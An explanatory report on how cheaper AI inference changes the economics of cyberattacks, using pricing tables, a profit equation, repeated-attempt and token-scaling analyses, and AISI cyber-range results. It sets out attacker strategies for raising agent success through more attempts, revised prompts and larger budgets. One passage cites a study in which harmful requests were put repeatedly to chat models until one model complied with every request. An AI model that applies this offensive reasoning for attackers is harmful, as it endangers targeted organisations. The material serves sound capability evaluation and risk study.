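# How the Falling Cost of Running AI Models Changes Who Can Carry Out Cyberattacks

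## Background: tokens, prices and kinds of attacker

A cyberattack is a malicious attempt to get into a computer system, network or device, usually to steal, alter or destroy what is on it. Until recently, skilled people had to do most of this work. AI systems can now do much of it, and their users pay according to how much text the system reads and writes. As that price falls, more people may be able to afford an attack, and some previously unprofitable attacks may become profitable. Nearly all the relevant measurements concern computer intrusion, which means breaking into systems and moving around inside them, rather than email fraud or attacks that flood a website with traffic.

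### Tokens, inference and agents

The AI models discussed here are large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and then produce text of their own, including computer code. Developers spend heavily on training a model, and each later use takes more computing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of evidence on general-purpose AI chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines inference as the process in which a model generates outputs from an input. Inference compute is the computing this takes. An attacker who uses someone else's model pays only for inference, not for training. The same review uses "inference-time scaling" to mean giving a system more computing while it works so that it can solve harder problems. A user can therefore, to some degree, pay for a better result from the same model.

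Models process text in tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. In English, a token is about three quarters of a word, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. The ratio differs between languages, and two models can split the same passage into different numbers of tokens.

A language model by itself only returns text. An agent is a language model running in a loop with tools such as a command line. The model writes a command, the surrounding software (the "scaffolding") runs it and returns the result, and the model uses that result to choose the next step. An attempt is one complete run of an agent at one task or target. It ends when the agent succeeds, fails, or uses up its token budget, which is the maximum number of tokens its operator allows.

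### How providers charge

Most users reach the strongest models over the internet and pay the provider by the token. Providers keep separate prices for input tokens (everything the user or the tools send to the model), output tokens (everything the model writes) and cached input tokens, which the provider has already processed for an earlier request and stored. The rate card that OpenAI issues to enterprise customers gives the charge as a sum:

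cost = input tokens × input price + cached tokens × cached price + output tokens × output price

The table shows some standard prices, in US dollars per million tokens, between September and December 2026. They come from OpenAI's rate card, Anthropic's *Pricing* and DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*. OpenAI and Anthropic are American developers, and DeepSeek is Chinese.

| Provider | Model | Input | Cached input | Output |
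|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | $10.00 | $1.00 | $50.00 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $0.20 | $40.00 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 |
| DeepSeek | V4-Pro, peak hours | $1.32 | $0.044 | $3.96 |
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 5.5, prompts up to 100,000 tokens | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 |

The most expensive model here costs a hundred times as much per token as the cheapest, but the total cost of a job also depends on how many tokens each model uses. Many models generate hidden reasoning text before they answer. OpenAI bills this text as output and warns that a lower price per token does not always mean a lower total cost. Setting a model to reason for longer usually increases the number of tokens it uses without changing the price per token.

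In Anthropic's worked example, a one-hour agent coding session with Opus 5.5 that uses 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens costs $0.58, made up of $0.20 for input, $0.30 for output and $0.08 for running the session. If 40,000 of the input tokens come from the cache, the total drops to $0.428.

Caching saves far more on long runs, because the agent resends the whole history of the run to the model at each turn. In a run of 100 turns on Opus 5.5 where the history grows by 2,000 tokens a turn, 500 of them written by the model, the history is 200,000 tokens long at the last turn, but the inputs of all the turns add up to 10.1 million. Without caching, that input costs about $40. With caching, the user pays $5 per million tokens to store new material and $0.20 per million to reread old material, so the input costs about $3, provided that each turn follows the last within five minutes.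 Output adds $1 in both cases. Averaged over every token processed, the price is roughly $4.10 per million without caching and $0.40 with it. An agent's "price per token" is therefore always an average, which depends on how its operator runs it as well as on the price list.

Timing and prompt length also affect the price. Anthropic halves its prices for bulk requests that can wait, and DeepSeek halves its prices outside peak hours. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a doubled input price for prompts of more than 272,000 tokens. Someone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can obtain, run and modify, pays for hardware and electricity (or for rented machines) instead of a list price.

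### Flaws, exploits and the stages of an intrusion

A vulnerability is a weakness in the design, setup or operation of a computer system. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability to do something the system's owner did not permit. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Introduction to the Cyber Threat Environment* (2022) defines a zero-day as a vulnerability that the vendor does not yet know about and so has not fixed. An n-day is a vulnerability that is already public, where n is the number of days since its disclosure.

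For an attacker, zero-days and n-days differ mainly in cost. Finding a zero-day takes original research, and usually only well-resourced attackers have invested in it. With an n-day, someone else has already found the flaw and published a description, often in the vendor's notice accompanying the fix. The attacker still has to turn that description into a working exploit and find machines that have not been updated. Many intrusions need no software flaw. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security describes social engineering, the manipulation of people into giving up passwords or sending money, as an extremely common tactic.

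Getting in is only one part of an intrusion. MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour that sorts actions by their purpose. It has 15 such purposes, or "tactics", and the October 2026 version added techniques that rely on AI, as MITRE's *Updates* (2026) record. The tactics fall into five rough stages, to which a criminal has to add a sixth:

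1. Finding a target and preparing. Attackers gather information about possible victims (reconnaissance) and assemble the accounts, servers and tools they will need (resource development).
2. Getting in. They enter the network (initial access) and run their own code there (execution).
3. Staying in. They secure their foothold (persistence), keep a channel open to the machines they control (command and control), hide what they do (stealth) and disable security tools (defence impairment).
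4. Spreading. They map the network (discovery), steal passwords (credential access), obtain higher permissions (privilege escalation) and move from machine to machine (lateral movement).
5. Taking or damaging. They gather the data they came for (collection) and copy it out (exfiltration), or they disrupt and destroy systems (impact).
6. Making money. They demand a ransom, use stolen financial details for fraud, or sell data or access to others.

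An attacker may skip some tactics and return to others several times. ATT&CK has no separate tactic for the sixth stage and counts financial theft, including extortion, under impact. This stage is often the slow part for a criminal. In a ransomware attack, malicious software locks the victim's files until the victim pays. After the technical work is over, the criminals still have to negotiate, collect the payment and move it where the police cannot seize it. A spy doesn't need this stage, because the stolen information is what the spy was after.

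### Five kinds of attacker

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security groups attackers by motive: states act for geopolitical reasons, criminals for money, "hacktivists" for a cause. For a question about cost, their means matter more. RAND, an American research institute, grades operations on a five-level scale that Sella Nevo and colleagues devised in 2024 for a study of how to protect AI models from theft. Each level combines skill, staff, time, infrastructure and money, with budgets that run from at most $1,000 to at most $1 billion per operation. Five kinds of attacker can be set beside it:

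| Kind of attacker | Nearest operation on RAND's scale | Usual aim |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | One person with limited expertise, for several days | Curiosity, status, small sums |
| Solo criminals | One broadly capable person, for several weeks | Money |
| Organised criminal groups | Ten experienced professionals, for several months | Money |
| States with small cyber programmes | No level of their own | Espionage, pressure on opponents |
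| Leading cyber powers | 100 specialists for a year; for top priorities, 1,000 for several years | Espionage, sabotage |

The five kinds of attacker match RAND's levels only loosely, because the levels describe operations and one attacker can work at several of them. An experienced hacker who attacks thousands of machines indiscriminately, for example, counts at the lowest level. States with small programmes are not on the scale, though they probably belong between the criminal groups and the leading powers. They can also move up by spending more, since commercial suppliers sell intrusion tools and a growing international pool of specialists is for hire, as the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security points out. Hacktivists mostly have the means of novices or solo criminals. Disgruntled employees fall outside the five kinds because they already have the access that an outsider would use computing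 to get.

### The profit equation

A short equation connects the price of computing with the decision to attack:

expected profit per target = q(N) × V − P × N − F

N is the total number of tokens the attacker uses on one target, over all attempts. The chance that the attack succeeds, q, depends on N because an agent with more tokens can explore further or start again after a failure. How steeply q rises with N has to be measured, and on some targets it may stay near zero however large N is. An intrusion must get through every required stage, so q can never be higher than the chance of passing the hardest one.

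V is the value of a successful attack to the attacker, which may differ greatly from the victim's loss. A hospital that refuses to pay a ransom can lose millions while the criminals earn nothing. For criminals, V is therefore the average earned across all successful intrusions, including those where the victim doesn't pay. States rarely sell what they steal, so for them V is what they would be willing to pay for the information or the disruption.

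P is the average price per token across input, cached and output tokens. It is meaningful only for a given model, because another model may need more tokens or have a different chance of success. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives a price of $8 per million input tokens, down from $10 for the previous version, but the change in P × N for a particular attack also depends on how many tokens each version needs.

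F covers everything else: the attacker's own working time, servers, bought tools or passwords, the effort of getting access to a capable model, laundering the proceeds and the risk of prison. Some of these items hardly depend on the number of targets, so they add less per target when an attacker goes after many.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a criminal's AI agent uses 10 million tokens on each of many small firms and succeeds at one in fifty. Each success brings in $2,000 on average, so income averages $40 per target, and costs other than computing are $10 per target. At $4 per million tokens, computing costs $40 per target and the criminal loses an average of $10 on each. At $0.40 per million, computing costs $4 and the criminal earns an average of $26. Suppose an intelligence agency uses the same agent, with the same chance of success, against a target worth $5 million to it, and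 has other costs of $50,000. The same price cut raises its expected gain from $49,960 to $49,996, a negligible difference.

The attack is profitable whenever the first term is larger than the other two together, so a lower P matters most where computing makes up a large part of the cost. A lower P can also let an attacker afford a larger N, the number of tokens spent per target, which raises q as long as extra tokens still help. Both effects are weak when some other input is the binding constraint, meaning the scarce input that limits the attacker most.

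Lack of skill has been the main limit on novices. Without help, their q is close to zero. An agent can supply some of the missing skill, and how much depends on how many tokens they can buy with a small budget. A price cut could therefore let them try attacks that were previously beyond them, though they would still have to turn a successful intrusion into money, which they may know little about. Solo criminals have the skill, but they work alone, which limits how much they can do. They most resemble the criminal in the example because they have many low-value targets, and a fall of a few dollars in the cost of each attempt can determine whether a whole class of victims is worth attacking.

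Organised groups already pay for labour, tools and stolen access, and their larger saving may be in F if agents replace paid specialists. Cheap tokens let such a group attack more firms at once, up to the number its negotiators and money launderers can handle.

A state with a small programme can usually afford the tokens at today's prices but lacks experts, so the ability of the models it can obtain probably matters more than their price. Leading cyber powers also have the experts, and their token bill is small compared with the value of their main targets. A lower P might change their behaviour mainly towards low-priority targets that never justified a specialist's time.

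## How repeated attempts raise the chance of success

An attacker can raise q(N), the chance of success in the profit equation, by using more tokens on a target, either by running the agent longer or by restarting it after each failure. Restarting can work because a language model picks its words partly at random, so two runs of the same agent on the same target often take different routes, and one may succeed where the other failed.

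### One target, many attempts

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, and that attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one has no effect on the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Coverage is also written pass@k. For a set of tasks, it is the share that an agent solves at least once in k attempts.

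If an agent succeeds in 2% of its attempts, it has about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 35 attempts and a 90% chance in 114. If each attempt costs $20, 35 attempts cost the attacker $700 and 114 cost $2,280.

The cost per success follows from a simpler argument. In k attempts at a price of c each, the attacker spends c × k and can expect p × k successes, so

cost per success = c / p

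In the example, a success costs $1,000 on average, but someone with exactly $1,000, enough for 50 attempts, has a 36% chance of failing every time. Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* also reports the average cost per success, including failed runs. In its tests, this cost rose by a factor of 2 to 2.5 when agents had to pick their own targets within a wide domain.

Cutting the price of an attempt lowers the cost per success by the same proportion and raises the chance of success on a fixed budget. With $700, the attacker in the example has a chance of about 50% at $20 an attempt, 76% at $10 and 99.9% at $2. Below $2, further cuts save this attacker money but hardly raise the chance of success.

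### Large Language Monkeys

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured how coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one attempt, grows as the number of attempts increases. The models had 10,000 attempts at each problem in two sets of maths word problems, a set of formal proofs and a set of competitive programming problems. They had 250 attempts at each problem in SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real faults in open-source software. None of the tasks involved hacking.

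Coverage rose on all five tasks. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open-weight model, fixed 15.9% of the software faults with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time fixed 43% with one attempt. Gemma-2B, a very small model, solved 0.02% of the programming problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. These models are long out of date, but the cost comparison is still useful. The last column shows the total cost divided by the number of faults fixed.

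| Model | Attempts per fault | Faults fixed | Total cost | Cost per fault fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 5 | 29.6% | $10.80 | $0.12 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 24.0% | $39 | $0.54 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 26.7% | $51 | $0.64 |

Five attempts with the weak model fixed more faults than one attempt with either of the strong ones, at less than a third of the cost. But on the programming problems, the larger of two Llama models almost always solved more with the same amount of computing.

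A similar gap exists among current models. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) gave eleven agents four attempts at each of 250 tasks that required finding and repairing flaws in real software. One attempt with Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 67.1% of tasks and cost $1.85 on average. Four attempts with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost $0.16 together, and at least one succeeded on 73.6% of tasks. These figures overstate the benefit to a defender, because someone still has to work out which of the four patches is correct.

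### Where the power law comes from

In most of the data that Brown and colleagues collected, coverage roughly followed the curve

coverage ≈ exp(−a × k^−b)

where a and b are positive numbers fitted to each model and set of tasks. Once coverage is high, this means that the unsolved share shrinks as a power of k, which is slow. If b is 0.3, ten times as many attempts halve the unsolved share, and halving it again takes another tenfold increase. The formula for a single target predicts much faster progress. With p at 2%, every 34 or so further attempts halve the chance that the attacker is still without a success.

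Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explained the difference in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. They re-examined the results for 128 of the maths problems and another team's data on 159 harmful requests put many times to chat models. Each individual problem and request followed the fast curve. The slow curve appeared only in the average, because p differs from task to task. The easy tasks succeed within a few attempts, and those that remain have smaller and smaller values of p.

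If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the unsolved share after k attempts is exactly 1/(k + 1), the average of (1 − p)^k over all values of p. So 10% of tasks remain after 9 attempts and 1% after 99. If every task had a p of 50%, which gives the same average, only 0.2% would remain after 9. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, coverage follows a power law with exponent b if and only if the density of tasks near p = 0 behaves like p^(b − 1). A smaller b means that more tasks have a p close to zero. One model in their data, Llama 3 8B, complied with every harmful request within the permitted number of attempts. There was no group of very hard requests for this model, and its curve rose faster than any power law.

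Putting an average p into the formula therefore overestimates the chance of success over repeated attempts, as *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) points out. On CWE-bench, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded in 57.6% of single attempts. If all tasks were equally hard, its success rate within four attempts would be 97%, but the measured rate was 73.6%. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a better method, which estimates how much difficulty varies across tasks from a limited number of attempts, then predicts the share of tasks solved within a large number of attempts. Evaluators could use it to estimate what an attacker with a much bigger budget would achieve.

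How much targets vary in difficulty also affects which attackers benefit. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent has a 20% chance per attempt against half of all targets and 0.2% against the other half, and that the attacker can't tell them apart. The first attempt at a new target succeeds 10% of the time. After ten failures, the target is probably one of the hard ones, and the next attempt has only about a 2% chance. A criminal who doesn't care whom he robs does better to give up early and move on. At $20 an attempt, trying each target once costs about $200 per success. A spy who needs one particular target that turns out to be hard can expect to spend $10,000.

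*Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) found a similar drop inside single runs, where an agent can submit several candidate exploits. Of the 340 runs that submitted at least one candidate, 48.5% succeeded with the first. When the first failed, the second succeeded in 14.8% of cases, and from the third onward the success rate settled near 3% per candidate. One run submitted 243 candidates and reached its time limit without finding a working exploit.

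### Why hacking suits repetition

Coverage counts a task as solved if any attempt was right. To benefit from this, the user needs a verifier, a test that automatically checks whether an attempt worked. Brown and colleagues had no such test for the maths word problems, so they tried the usual substitutes, such as choosing the most common answer. As the number of attempts increased from 100 to 10,000, a small Llama model's coverage on one set of problems rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the share of problems where the best of these methods picked the right answer rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

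In many hacking tasks, attackers can tell whether an attempt worked by checking whether an exploit gave them unauthorized access or a stolen password opened the account. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues call offensive success "self-certifying". Defense is harder to verify, because a patch that stops one attack may not stop a variant of it.

In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, the security researcher Sean Heelan describes giving agents built on Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 a previously unknown flaw in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript code. He asked them for exploits in six scenarios with different defences, and software checked whether each exploit did something that QuickJS normally can't do. With ten runs per agent, they produced more than 40 working exploits. GPT-5.2 succeeded in all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 in four. An Opus 4.5 run that used its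 full budget of 30 million tokens cost about $30. The JavaScript engines in the main web browsers are at least ten times more complex than QuickJS, so $30 would probably achieve less against them.

Repetition also needs a target that the attacker can reset. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) calls a target "non-stateful" if an attacker can return it to its starting condition or copy it, as with a program file on the attacker's own computer. A "stateful" target, such as a login page that locks an account after several wrong passwords, keeps a record of earlier attempts.

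Most of this team worked at Princeton University, and their experiment asked how far an attacker could improve an agent with a fixed amount of computing and no outside help. The budget was 8 hours of work on an H100, an Nvidia chip for AI, at a cost of less than $36. The model was the open-weight Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, and the test consisted of 36 tasks from a hacking competition for high-school students. The basic agent solved 58% of them in one attempt on average. The team compared five ways to spend the budget:

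- repeating the attempt
- allowing each attempt more steps
- having the model revise its instructions after each failure
- training the model further on its own successes
- having the model redesign the software around it

On targets that could be reset, the best of them improved the result by more than 40% in relative terms, to above 81%, at a cost of about $1 per task.

Repeating the same attempt clearly raised the chance of success, and the budget allowed up to 33 rounds. Revising the instructions between rounds worked better, even with at most 15 rounds, because the model could use what had gone wrong before. These attempts were therefore not independent, so a figure based on plain repetition understates what an attacker who revises the instructions can do. On stateful targets, the attacker gets only one attempt and has to use the budget to prepare the agent beforehand.

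The size of the gain depends on how often the model succeeds at the first attempt. A newer model that already solves nearly all of these tasks at the first attempt has little to gain, and one that faces much harder tasks may gain less per dollar. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) also found that success rises steadily with spending when models attempt Cybench, a set of tasks from professional-level hacking competitions.

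### Where repetition stops helping

If p is zero, coverage stays at zero however many attempts the attacker pays for. The Pythia models, which had seen little computer code in training, solved none of the programming problems in *Large Language Monkeys* in 10,000 attempts each. Weaker models today have much the same problem with the hardest kinds of exploit, where using a better model helps but making more attempts with a weak one does not. In *ExploitGym* (2026), GPT-5.5 succeeded 22 times and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 12 times against the kernel, the core of an operating system, and no other model succeeded more than once. *ExploitBench* (2026) followed nine agents through the stages of an exploit. Eight stalled partway, often with plenty of their budget left, while Mythos Preview reached the end with the same budget.

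A run of failures doesn't prove that p is zero, however. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) notes that eight runs at a task with a p of 10% will all fail 43% of the time. With 95% confidence, k failures in a row rule out only values of p above about 3/k, so after 10,000 failures p could still be 0.03%. Whether so small a p is zero for practical purposes depends on the price of an attempt. At $20 an attempt, each success would cost about $67,000 on average, which is too expensive for a solo criminal but affordable for a leading cyber power. At $0.20 an attempt, it would cost about $670.

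Repetition also helps little when an agent makes the same error on every attempt, such as misunderstanding the program. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) tested an agent on 100 known flaws in the Linux kernel, giving it only the published fix for each flaw and asking it to trigger the flaw. The agent succeeded on 56 flaws in one run and 52 in another, for a combined total of 63 different flaws. If every flaw had been equally hard, the two runs would have covered about 79. A third run on the remaining flaws added one, and further runs added none.

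*UpSkill* (2026), a paper on making a model's attempts more varied, suggests counting an "effective number of attempts" that is smaller than k, the actual number. Survey statisticians make a similar correction when they interview several people from one household. Applied to attempts, their usual formula is k / (1 + (k − 1) × r), where r is the correlation between two attempts. With a correlation of 0.1, 100 attempts count as about 9 independent ones. The formula is only a crude guide, but it explains why an attacker may gain more by changing the model than by running the same one again. In CWE-bench, the best single agent completed 198 of the 250 repair tasks in four attempts. The three leading agents together completed 226, though with twelve attempts in total. None of the eleven agents completed the hardest 20 tasks.

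The benefit of repeated attempts varies greatly between tasks and models. GPT-6 Astra completed 87.2% of 50 office and desktop tasks in one attempt and 88.0% in five, according to *cua-speedrun* (2026), because it either always completed or always failed nearly every task. On game-programming tasks in *CUA-SWE* (2026), the same model completed 37.9% in one attempt and 62.1% in three. Hacking tasks have often been like the game-programming tasks, with the same model succeeding on some attempts and failing on others. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) tested two models on 79 of the high-school competition tasks and found such mixed results on 57% of the tasks for one model and 49% for the other.

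*From Controlled to the Wild* (2026) recommends combining the findings of repeated runs when testing real systems, since different runs may uncover different flaws. *MobileCybench* (2026) ran agents twice on each of its tests of mobile apps. The second run was useful because agents succeeded on some tests in only one of the two runs. But when both runs succeeded, they nearly always found the same flaw, so repeated runs may not uncover many different flaws.

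Checking whether a reported flaw is real is harder than checking whether a finished exploit works. In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, Heelan (2025) gave three models 100 runs each at finding a flaw that he had already found by hand. OpenAI's o3 reported it in 8 runs, Claude Sonnet 3.7 in 3 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 in none. But o3 also produced 28 false reports, and someone who did not already know the flaw would have had to check them all. When he gave o3 nearly four times as much code to read, it found the flaw in only 1 run of 100. At that rate, an even chance of finding the flaw takes 69 runs, up from 9. Models have improved greatly since then, and a later bug search with Claude Mythos Preview used about a thousand runs, but checking is still slow. *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (2026) analysed 300 bug searches by a small Qwen model and found that testing a suspected flaw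 took 11 times as long as thinking of it. The agents dropped 63% of these tests before reaching a conclusion. Some of the testing runs on ordinary processors, so cheaper tokens lower only part of its cost.

Real targets can also notice an attack and block it. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p and gets the attacker locked out for good with probability d. The chance of ever succeeding is then at most p/(p + d), however much the attacker spends. If p is 2% and d is 5%, that limit is about 29%. Heelan expects the risk of lockout to matter for most of an intrusion. Attackers can develop an exploit offline, on their own copy of the software, and use it once it works. But getting in, moving between machines, keeping access and copying data out all involve some trial and error inside the victim's network, where one wrong step can end the operation.

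*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) tested this on a simulated military network. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 took over all 15 machines in about 48 hours when nobody defended them. It took over none when a second AI agent defended the network, including when that defender ran on a smaller model with a 30-minute head start. The test included only a handful of runs, and few real networks have such a defender yet. Being blocked also matters less to a criminal, who can move on to another company, than to a spy who wants that network's files and has to find another way in.

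## How longer runs carry agents further through an attack

An attacker who restarts a failed attempt loses the agent's progress. Raising the token budget of a single attempt instead lets the agent continue from where it is. This helps most in intrusions with many steps, where later steps build on earlier ones.

### What an agent does with more tokens

Suppose an attack has 32 steps and an agent gets each one right 90% of the time. If the first mistake ends the attack, only 3% of attempts succeed. If the agent can notice a failed step and retry it once with the same odds, 72% succeed, and a third try raises this to 97%. Real agents gain less because they tend to repeat their errors. Still, recovery matters more in longer attacks, and it uses more tokens, especially when one hard step takes dozens of tries.

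The agent also has to keep track of which machines it has reached, which passwords it holds, and which routes it has already tried. This gets harder as the run goes on, because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. That limit, the context window, is as low as 200,000 tokens for some recent models. A run can still reach 50 million tokens, since every rereading of the history counts towards the total. When the history gets too long, the software around the model has the model write a summary, which replaces the earlier turns. Evaluators call this compaction. It lets the agent continue almost indefinitely, but the agent loses any detail the summary leaves out.

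Until late 2025, most models made poor use of long runs. The *Model Evaluation* of GPT-5.2-Codex by Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, found that the model knew the individual techniques but could not reliably put them in order and adapt them over a long operation. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* of its successor, GPT-5.3-Codex, reports that the model completed none of the scenarios in CyScenarioBench, the company's set of simulated attacks with several phases. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes models that write code or analyse a network well but fail when they have to combine such tasks or repair their own errors. By September 2026, models did much better. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports average success rates on the same scenarios of 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 59% for GPT-6 Astra.

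### Ten to fifty times the usual budget

Evaluators normally cap the tokens, time or turns (rounds of command and result) that an agent may use, to keep tests affordable and comparable. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, worked with Irregular to find out whether agents could do more than these capped tests showed. Each tested models from November 2025 and earlier on some of its private hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns.

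AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that newer models made productive use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Older models improved too, but less. The models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that those tasks were beyond them. The average run at the 50 million limit cost only about $10.

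Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. For example, AISI suggests that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, a gain of about 5 points per doubling. The samples were large enough to show the effect but too small to measure the success rates precisely, and AISI can't fully separate the models' contribution from that of the surrounding software.

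*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up by a team mostly at AISI, uses results from ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026. The models attempted 71 "capture-the-flag" tasks, in which an agent has to break into a target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. All ten were still improving when they reached 50 million tokens, though a rate of only one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens was enough to count as improving. Newer models solved more of the tasks, did so more consistently, and wrote fewer tokens on those they could solve.

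An attacker could instead split the same tokens among many shorter attempts, but this doesn't help with tasks that are too long for any one of them. In AISI's illustration, 25 attempts of 2 million tokens cost no more than one of 50 million. If every task had a 5% chance of success per short attempt, at least one of the 25 would succeed 72% of the time, compared with 30% for the single long attempt. But tasks differ in difficulty, and some take more than 2 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues compared the two approaches on other subjects and found that splitting a budget over several shorter runs helped most with self-contained questions and least with tasks where the agent works in an environment that keeps the results of its earlier actions, as a hacked network does.

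### From 1.7 steps to 9.8

Capture-the-flag tasks mostly test one skill at a time. To measure whole intrusions, AISI had experts build cyber ranges, simulated networks for practising or testing attacks. "The Last Ones" imitates a 32-step attack on a company, from first exploring the network to controlling all of it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a network of about 20 machines in four sections and estimates that a human expert would need around 20 hours to complete the attack. "Cooling Tower" is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. In both, the agent starts with access to the network, so neither tests breaking in.

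*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, the oldest, completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps in one simulated attack, and Claude Opus 4.6, the newest, completed 9.8. Raising the limit to 100 million tokens increased the number of steps completed by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. The best run completed 22 steps. In a seven-step industrial attack, the most recent models averaged 1.2 to 1.4 steps.

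The 59% figure almost certainly refers to Opus 4.6, because *Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities* gives that model's average with the extended budget as about 15.6 steps, 59% more than 9.8. The percentage measures progress along the chain, not the chance of finishing, which was still zero for every model in the study.

Running the agent for more steps required no particular technical skill, so a novice with enough money could do it too.

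### The log-linear formula

The pattern in AISI's results can be written as

S = a + b × log10(N)

N is the number of tokens the agent uses, and S is either its success rate or the average number of steps it completes. On a chart with a logarithmic scale for tokens, the formula gives a straight line.

The constant b is the slope, the amount S gains when N grows tenfold, so doubling N adds about 0.3 × b. The constant a is the value of S at N = 1. This has no practical meaning if N counts single tokens, since no agent achieves anything with one token. If N counts units of 10 million tokens instead, a is the value of S at 10 million tokens. For Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones, the two averages then give a = 9.8 and b = 5.8, so doubling the budget adds about 1.7 steps.

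Each further token adds less progress than the one before. On the Opus 4.6 line, going from 10 million tokens to 20 million adds 1.7 steps, while going from 90 million to 100 million adds less than 0.3. If the line continued, reaching an average of 32 steps would take about 67 billion tokens, nearly 700 times the largest budget AISI tried. This extrapolation gives an idea of how poor a substitute extra tokens are for a better model, but it is not a forecast, because the average cannot rise forever and the later steps may be harder or easier than the earlier ones.

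Better models get further through an attack on the same number of tokens, and they often gain more from additional tokens. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* describes a chart in which GPT-4o's curve flattens early, while the newest models' curves climb steeply after the first million tokens. Cheaper tokens barely help an attacker whose model has a nearly flat curve, because running it longer gets it little further.

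Under the formula, if the price per token falls by 90%, an attacker who keeps spending the same amount gets ten times as many tokens and completes b more steps. This is true whether the budget is $10 or $10,000, as long as both are on the straight part of the line. The extra profit can vary widely, though. Five or six more steps are worth a great deal to a criminal if they get him to something he can sell, but little if the attack still stops short of that.

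### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced two months after Opus 4.6, was the first model to finish The Last Ones. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it did so in 3 of 10 runs with 100 million tokens each and completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Opus 4.6. Changing the model therefore added about as many steps as giving Opus 4.6 ten times the tokens. Mythos Preview did not complete Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the part of that network made up of ordinary office computers, so the result is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

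The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 runs, a figure AISI later put at 3 of 10. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. A model that succeeds in 3 of 10 could have a true rate anywhere from 7% to 65%, and one that succeeds in 6 of 10 anywhere from 26% to 88%, so the two versions of Mythos Preview may differ less on The Last Ones than their results suggest.

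By the summer, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 were completing nearly all of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, as The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* notes, so the test had become too easy to show differences between the leading models. The best open-weight model had reached the level of the closed models of November 2025.

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, its hardest range so far, with help from the security company SpecterOps. The range simulates a firm that does sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research networks. Its security is much stronger than in The Last Ones, and the designers did not deliberately build in a way through. The agent had to gain administrative control of the research network.

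AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the counts as 12 of 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The difference from GPT-5.6 Sol is far too large to be luck, although 12 successes in a row are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 22%. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop these models from helping with attacks.

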